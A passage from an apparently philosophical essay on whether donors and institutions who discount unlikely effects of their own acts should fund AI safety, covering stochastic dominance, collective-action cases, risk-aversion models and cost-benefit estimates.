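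In the last two columns, A is certain to add 10, while B adds either nothing or 20 + *x*. Anyone who is averse to risk in their own contribution will choose A if *x* is small enough. Someone who values each contribution at its square root will choose A whenever *x* is below 20. (A footnote in the paper puts this limit at 2.5, which doesn't fit the paper's table.) At *x* = 19, this person chooses an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20 over an even chance of one worth 10 or 39.

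The example is artificial because the coin makes B succeed exactly when the world would otherwise have gone badly. But Tarsney's results imply that enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can create the same conflict even when B's success doesn't depend on how the world would otherwise have gone.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that purely benevolent people must respect stochastic dominance. This is very plausible in Swap and sweeten, but the Twin Earth proof shows that people who respect stochastic dominance must either be fanatics or let events they can't affect influence their choices. Some will doubt that benevolence requires either.

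### Rio and Renzo

In a second case, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, assumed here to be as bad as losing half a life. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four people or nobody, and if both choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. The table shows the total lives saved, minus the harm.

| | Renzo chooses safe | Renzo chooses risky |
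|---|---|---|
| Rio chooses safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Rio chooses risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Two people can each save 1.5 lives for certain or take a risk that saves two on average. If both are risk-averse enough about their own contribution (for example, if they value it at its square root), each picks the safe project whatever the other does. Together they save three lives, although they would have been certain to save four if both had taken the risk.

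Benevolent people can also fail to get the best result. For example, two friends who want to meet for lunch might guess wrongly about which restaurant the other will choose. Greaves and colleagues set such cases aside because mistaken beliefs explain the failure. Rio and Renzo make no mistakes and agree on every probability, so their failure must come from their preferences.

This argument is less secure than the one from stochastic dominance. Hong and Liu, another of the paper's pairs, both care only about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is averse to risk in that total and Liu isn't. Each makes the best choice by their own standards, yet together they get a result that is certainly worse than another they could have had. Greaves and colleagues reply that perhaps one of the two isn't truly benevolent, or that mismatched attitudes to risk should count as an excuse, as mistaken beliefs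 do. Both replies are possible, but they make the test look tailored to its result. In a talk on this work, Greaves also acknowledges that no individual can make both people act differently, so some will deny that the bad result shows a lack of benevolence. St. Jules raises a similar objection to collective difference-making.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being risk-averse about what they achieve together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone, caring about what the group achieves is nearly the same as caring about how the world goes.

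People who prefer bednets may dislike unknown probabilities more than they dislike risk. Trials show roughly what bednets do, but nobody can run a trial of preventing extinction. Economists call a preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. It supports bednets only if it applies to the donor's own effect, because humanity's overall prospects are highly uncertain whatever the donor does. Greaves and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion about one's own effect need not conflict with stochastic dominance, but that it can lead to the same collective failure.

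Their example uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two people each pick an urn, one betting on red and the other on black. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and, say, 10.5 with the second. If the chance of winning with the second urn could be as low as 40%, a very cautious person values that bet at 4.2 lives and chooses the first urn, which is worth 5. But when both people choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. If both are this cautious, they therefore save 10 lives, whereas they would have been certain to save 10.5 if both had chosen the second urn.

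### From disliking risk to ignoring small chances

Difference-making discounters aren't necessarily risk-averse. They choose Act B in Swap and sweeten, and they choose the risky project in the case of Rio and Renzo, because a 50% chance is far above any of the usual thresholds for ignoring a probability. So neither example, as it stands, is an objection to their view.

The general argument carries over, because a discounter's aim is agent-relative in the same way as Evie's. If benevolence requires respect for stochastic dominance, the baseline discounting rules aren't purely benevolent either, but showing this requires separate examples with small probabilities, such as the one with 100 states. In Kosonen's example of the space programmes, Baseline State Discounting violates even statewise dominance. Greaves and colleagues treat statewise dominance as a minimal requirement of benevolence,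 and difference-making risk aversion satisfies it when one person acts alone.

The collective argument also applies here if the group is larger. Suppose 20,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or back a risky project. A machine will then draw one donor's number at random, and if that donor backed a risky project, it will save 40,000 people. Under Buffon's threshold, each donor ignores the 1 in 20,000 chance and saves one life, so together they save 20,000. If they had all taken the risk, they would have been certain to save 40,000, whereas Kosonen's asteroid operators might all have missed.

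The two attitudes also respond differently to higher stakes. Someone who values their own contribution at the square root of the number of lives it saves would switch from saving 2.5 lives to a 1 in 370 million chance of preventing extinction if more than about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ future lives depended on it. A discounter whose threshold is above that chance would never switch.

### Meaning, integrity and the limits of duty

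Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people who share Evie's feelings want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who gives the same money to prevent extinction and makes no difference may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues mention that Monton argues along these lines against maximising expected value in Pascalian cases.

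Greaves and colleagues reply that this defence may undermine itself. If Evie wanted to find meaning through benevolence, it is odd for her to find it in a preference that conflicts with benevolence. They call this preference a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This is a good reply to donors who thought they were simply doing the most good, but it is less effective against someone who openly wants part of their life's work to be their own achievement, as a doctor might want to treat patients rather than fund a hospital. Greaves and colleagues don't call all such preferences wrong. They leave open whether things other than benevolence matter morally, and they accept that some people may favour global health out of compassion or justice.

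The wish for meaning doesn't explain every case. People also object when somebody else spends a large health budget on a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though this doesn't make their own lives less meaningful. They may care about what their society achieves. But if society's effect is what matters, the relevant probability is the chance that the whole AI safety field makes a difference, which is far larger than the chance that one donor does.

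One could also defend caring about one's own effect by appealing to personal responsibility. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Many philosophers think Jim has a strong reason not to shoot, even if he should do it, and Williams connected that reason with integrity. Greaves and colleagues reply that Jim's reluctance openly conflicts with benevolence, whereas people usually intend their difference-making preferences to express benevolence.

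Integrity is also an awkward basis for discounting because it gives people a reason to pay *more* attention to the harm they themselves might do. An AI company that felt responsible for its own acts would be especially troubled by adding 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe, yet under Buffon's threshold it could ignore that increase.

Other defenders might appeal to limits on what morality demands. The philosopher Cullity describes how a theory that tells people to produce the best outcomes seems too demanding, both because it reaches into every part of life and because it asks for deep sacrifices. *Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* (2025) distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that permit not doing it. If someone can save a stranger's life only by bruising another person's arm, they must do so unless a permitting reason applies. Having to make a large personal sacrifice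 might be such a reason, and could allow a donor to keep the $10,000.

A sacrifice of that kind can't explain why the donor may choose bednets over AI safety, since both gifts cost the same. Explaining that would require a broader freedom to decide whom to help. Unruh, quoted in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, defends such a freedom and regards the duty of beneficence as limited from the start. The post objects that nobody should be free to let others die when saving them requires no sacrifice. Unruh's view would fit the way many people give. It would let donors choose either bednets or AI safety, and those who chose bednets wouldn't have to believe that their chance of averting a catastrophe is worth nothing.

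## What does each rule recommend to people deciding about AI safety work?

People who ignore unlikely effects of their own acts reach different conclusions about AI safety depending on how much influence they have. The table covers five decisions, each a choice between AI safety and something with a small but certain benefit. "Yes" means someone following the rule chooses AI safety. The thresholds are Buffon's (1 in 10,000), Condorcet's (1 in 144,768) and Monton's (1 in 2 quadrillion).

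| Decision | Plain expected value | Ignoring unlikely outcomes | Ignoring unlikely effects of one's own act | Counting the group's effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor gives $10,000 | Yes | Yes at all three | Buffon no, Condorcet no, Monton yes | Yes at all three | The gift has a 1 in 370 million chance of averting a catastrophe, while the whole field's budget has a 1 in 2,000 chance. |
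| A researcher picks a career | Yes | Yes at all three | Buffon no, Condorcet yes, Monton yes | Yes at all three | On the logarithmic model, one more recruit has about a 1 in 62,500 chance of averting a catastrophe. |
| An employee of an AI company opposes a release | Yes | Yes at all three | Buffon no, Condorcet yes, Monton yes | Yes at all three | If the release carries a 1 in 4,000 risk and the employee has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping it, the employee's own chance is 1 in 40,000. |
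| A foundation spends $1 billion in a year | Yes | Yes at all three | Yes at all three | Yes at all three | The money has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of averting a catastrophe. |
| A legislature funds Shulman and Thornley's programme | Yes | Yes at all three | Yes at all three | Yes at all three | The programme has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. |

The outcome-based verdict is the same in every row because it depends on the risk of catastrophe, which is far above all three thresholds whoever is deciding. But a naive discounter who shares LeCun's estimate that the risk from AI is less than 1 in 10,000 and uses Buffon's threshold would answer "no" in the first four rows. The legislature could still fund its programme, because most of the money goes to preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, whose risks are well above the threshold.

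The researcher's "yes" depends on the logarithmic model's assumption that the total risk is above 20%. Scaling the model's estimate down to a 5% risk gives a chance of 1 in 250,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold. Kosonen accepts that some large donors and some people who work directly on existential risk may have a chance of making a difference that is too large to ignore. If so, the No Difference Argument would excuse only people with little influence, even if it were sound.

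The employee's figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a rule's recommendation depends on a person's position. A chief executive who can stop the same release alone has a 1 in 4,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is above Buffon's threshold. If a thousand engineers contribute equally to the system, each adds 1 in 4 million to the risk and may ignore that addition under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the economist Charles Jones describes similar reasoning among AI companies. Each company thinks that slowing down wouldn't change what happens, so it may as well race. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma and suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research. A government could impose the tax without persuading each company that its own restraint would matter.

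### Risk aversion instead of a threshold

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy modelled a more gradual way of giving little weight to long shots, without a discounting threshold. Duffy compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk under several kinds of risk aversion, treating aversion to bad outcomes separately from aversion to achieving nothing.

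Only one model, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), concerns outcomes. It gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Duffy defined the states by whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

The other three models concern the difference the donor makes. Duffy and a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, adapted REU by ranking the changes a project might cause from worst to best and giving extra weight to the worst (DMREU). In weighted linear utility (WLU), the extra weight depends on a loss's size rather than its rank. Under both, a project to reduce existential risk gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under the third, expected difference made (EDM), the project gets credit simply for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. The donor is instead averse to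 uncertainty about how much the project lowers that probability, or whether it raises it.

Duffy modelled a "risky" and a "conservative" project to reduce existential risk. The risky one does more good on average, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Each project appears twice, once with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores below are orders of magnitude of risk-weighted value per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

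| Project | No risk aversion | DMREU, moderate | WLU, moderate | EDM, high ambiguity aversion | REU, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, long benefits | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
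| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aversion to bad outcomes largely preserves the case for existential risk work, but aversion to making no difference can reverse it. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports a similar split over insects, which may not be sentient. One kind of risk aversion favours helping them, and two others count against it. Strong ambiguity aversion can also weaken the case for risky projects under the outcome-based model, risk-weighted expected utility. It lowers the value of the risky project with long-lasting benefits from 4 to −4, while the conservative project stays at 3.

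The negative scores don't require extreme caution. Someone who maximises expected value would accept at least a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain. Under DMREU, someone who insists on at least a 3% chance would reject all the existential risk projects that Duffy considered.

In a simple version of the model, the person raises each probability of success to a fixed power before multiplying by the stakes. A demand for 3% then implies a power of about 1.31, which divides the weight of a 3% chance by three and the weight of a 1 in 370 million chance by about 480. Attitudes that look mild in ordinary gambles can therefore lead a small donor to heavily discount their chance of making a difference.

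The negative scores come from the possibility of causing a catastrophe, which these models magnify. A difference-making discounter also ignores the chance that a small gift does harm, and so never gives it a negative value. The two attitudes can also give opposite advice about splitting money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide gifts between charities. But a foundation whose budget is just large enough to reach its discounting threshold has a reason to concentrate its spending, because each half of the budget would fall below the threshold and be valued at zero.

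A small donation to AI safety can be likely to lower the risk slightly even if it is very unlikely to decide the outcome. If that slight reduction counts as a likely effect, EDM gives no reason to ignore it. But paying Bostrom's mugger is also certain to give Pascal a slightly better chance of his thousand quadrillion happy days, so counting small improvements in one's chances as effects would leave nothing to discount. A discounter could count the donation's effect but not the mugger's only by distinguishing real physical chances from a person's uncertainty, and it is unclear which of these a donation to AI safety changes.

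Duffy's specific numbers are weaker evidence than the pattern in the results, because many inputs are guesses, the existential risk projects are not specific to AI, and the models apply to small amounts of money spent once. Rethink Priorities plans to keep calculating expected value and to use REU and WLU alongside it to find options that do well under several theories.

### Choosing among AI safety projects

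A preference for likely effects also changes which AI safety projects look best. Someone who ignores a project's chance of averting extinction can still count its other benefits, such as preventing fraud or catching faults in medical software.

Some projects do well under both rules. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If so, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. That reduction, 1 in 500, is well above Buffon's threshold, and many of the same measures would help against a pandemic that could kill billions. AI safety has less evidence of this kind because there is no record of how often medium-sized AI disasters happen. Difference-making discounters therefore have reason to favour work on frequent, well-documented harms, even if other work is much more likely to prevent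 extinction.

St. Jules, who objected to collective difference-making, suggests that an individual could also affect the long-term future by improving the values of future AI systems. Because those values can vary by degrees, while extinction either happens or doesn't, one person may be much more likely to improve them slightly than to decide whether humanity survives. A slight improvement could still matter enormously if it lasted.

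Suppose the researcher in the table could instead work on the values of AI systems, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the whole future better by one part in a million. With 12 trillion future lives at stake, that chance is worth 12,000 lives in expectation. The 1 in 62,500 chance of averting extinction is worth 192 million lives, or 16,000 times as much, so someone who maximises expected value chooses the work on extinction. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to their own effect ignores the chance of averting extinction and chooses the work on AI systems' values.

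The suggestion might even help the small donor. Suppose $10,000 pays for a study with a 10% chance of influencing how a company trains its models. If it does, there is a 5% chance that the influence survives in later models, and then a 5% chance that one of those models shapes the long-term future. The chance of a lasting effect is therefore 1 in 4,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. The study would do more expected good than spending the money on bednets if a lasting effect were worth more than 10,000 lives, or about one part in 1.2 billion of the future.

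These figures are easy to adjust, though. If the influence has a 1% chance of surviving instead of 5%, the overall chance falls to 1 in 20,000 and Buffon's threshold excludes it. The study might also make the models' values worse. An improvement of one part in 1.2 billion is at least as hard to verify as a 1 in 370 million chance of averting extinction. The donor has replaced a tiny probability with a tiny effect, so anyone who discounts because they distrust speculative estimates has little reason to trust this one more.

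The timing of extinction is also a matter of degree. Delaying it by one day would give 8 billion people one more day each, or about 22 million years of life in total. A campaigner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a delay could count that chance under any of the three thresholds, even if their chance of preventing extinction was too small to count. Difference-making discounters can therefore have a reason to slow dangerous projects, although they would also have to count any similar chance of speeding one up.

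### The case from people alive today

The case for AI safety work doesn't always depend on counting trillions of future lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a gift with a 1 in 370 million chance of averting it saves about 22 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the same gift bought bednets. That is about $460 per life. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* reaches a similar figure of $375 by assuming that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of a 10% risk. The two figures aren't independent, because both calculations assume that the money removes 1% of the risk.

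Spending $10,000 breaks even at a 1 in 3.2 billion chance. Kosonen's original estimate of 1 in 10 billion falls below that, and so do the newer estimates if the risk is only 0.38% or if the field's budget removes only 0.1% of the risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* concludes that, counting only present people, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the best alternatives. A strong preference for existential risk work would then depend on disputed claims about how much it achieves and how much animals matter.

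Ignoring unlikely outcomes excludes space settlement and other remote futures, but this need not change someone's decision about AI safety work. A donor who ignores unlikely effects of their own action could decide differently, because they would give no weight to a 1 in 370 million chance of making a difference.

Legislatures can argue for reducing catastrophic risk from the benefits to people alive today, using the methods they already use for road safety. Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, equivalent to saving about 181,500 lives across the population. Valuing each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discounting future benefits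 by 7% a year, they estimate that the programme is worth $646 billion. Americans already alive receive $517 billion of that, which exceeds the programme's cost of less than $400 billion.

A difference-making discounter can object to this method when the probabilities are smaller. A road safety rule that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in a million saves about 330 people, so it is almost certain to save somebody. A programme that lowers everyone's risk equally by making a catastrophe 1 in a million less likely to kill them also saves about 330 people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Standard cost-benefit analysis values the two equally. Someone who applies Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold to the probability that the government's action makes a difference would pay for the road rule and assign no value to the catastrophe programme.

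Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also gives no weight to future generations. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life, in years of consumption

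Jones suggests cautious values. The risk is 1%, and 1% more spending lowers it by 0.01% of its size, a responsiveness of 0.01. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the risk, the responsiveness and the 180 years gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income could be justified. In the full model, with a risk of 1% over a decade, half of it avoidable, the best share of income to spend is 15.8%. The average best share over a range of assumptions is just above 8%, but Gilson reports that it was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it.

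In the same model, a discounter's decision can depend on the budgeting period. With Jones's main assumptions, spending 1% of national income every year for ten years lowers the risk by about 1 in 3,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. One year of that spending lowers it by about 1 in 29,000, which is below the threshold. A legislature that used Buffon's threshold would fund a ten-year programme if it voted once, but could reject every instalment if it voted annually.

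### Pooling money and joining organisations

Foundations have the same difficulty with grants. A $1 billion budget has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of averting a catastrophe, but a single $10 million grant has about a 1 in 370,000 chance. Condorcet's threshold lies between the two, so trustees who used it could approve the budget and then reject every grant. Since they control the whole budget, they can reasonably judge it as one choice.

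A small donor doesn't gain that control by giving through the foundation. Adding $10,000 to its $1 billion still changes the risk by about 1 in 370 million. The foundation's chance of success depends on all its money, and it would spend the $1 billion without this donor. Giving through a large fund may have practical advantages, such as better research, but under a rule about one's own effect, these change the recommendation only if they greatly increase what the gift achieves.

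A binding agreement can change what a rule recommends. Suppose 37,000 people each promise $10,000 on condition that everyone else signs, and all but one have signed. The last signature releases $370 million that would otherwise go elsewhere, so it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Earlier signatories can't be sure of having that effect because they don't know whether everyone else will sign.

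Donors who ignore probabilities below Condorcet's threshold can change their minds about AI safety after winning a lottery. Suppose 2,600 such donors each put in $10,000 and the winner decides where all $26 million goes. The winner's choice has about a 1 in 142,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, just above the threshold, so the winner funds AI safety. Before the draw, however, each donor's chance of both winning and averting a catastrophe is still 1 in 370 million, which they ignore. They would prefer to commit the prize to bednets in advance, knowing that they would want to break the commitment if they won.

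Joining a large organisation helps to the extent that the job gives someone control over decisions. If a grantmaker allocates $50 million a year 10% more effectively than a replacement would, they add the equivalent of $5 million a year. Over ten years, that contribution has about a 1 in 74,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is above Condorcet's threshold. An assistant who does the job no better than the next applicant adds almost nothing to the organisation's chance of success, however large its budget.
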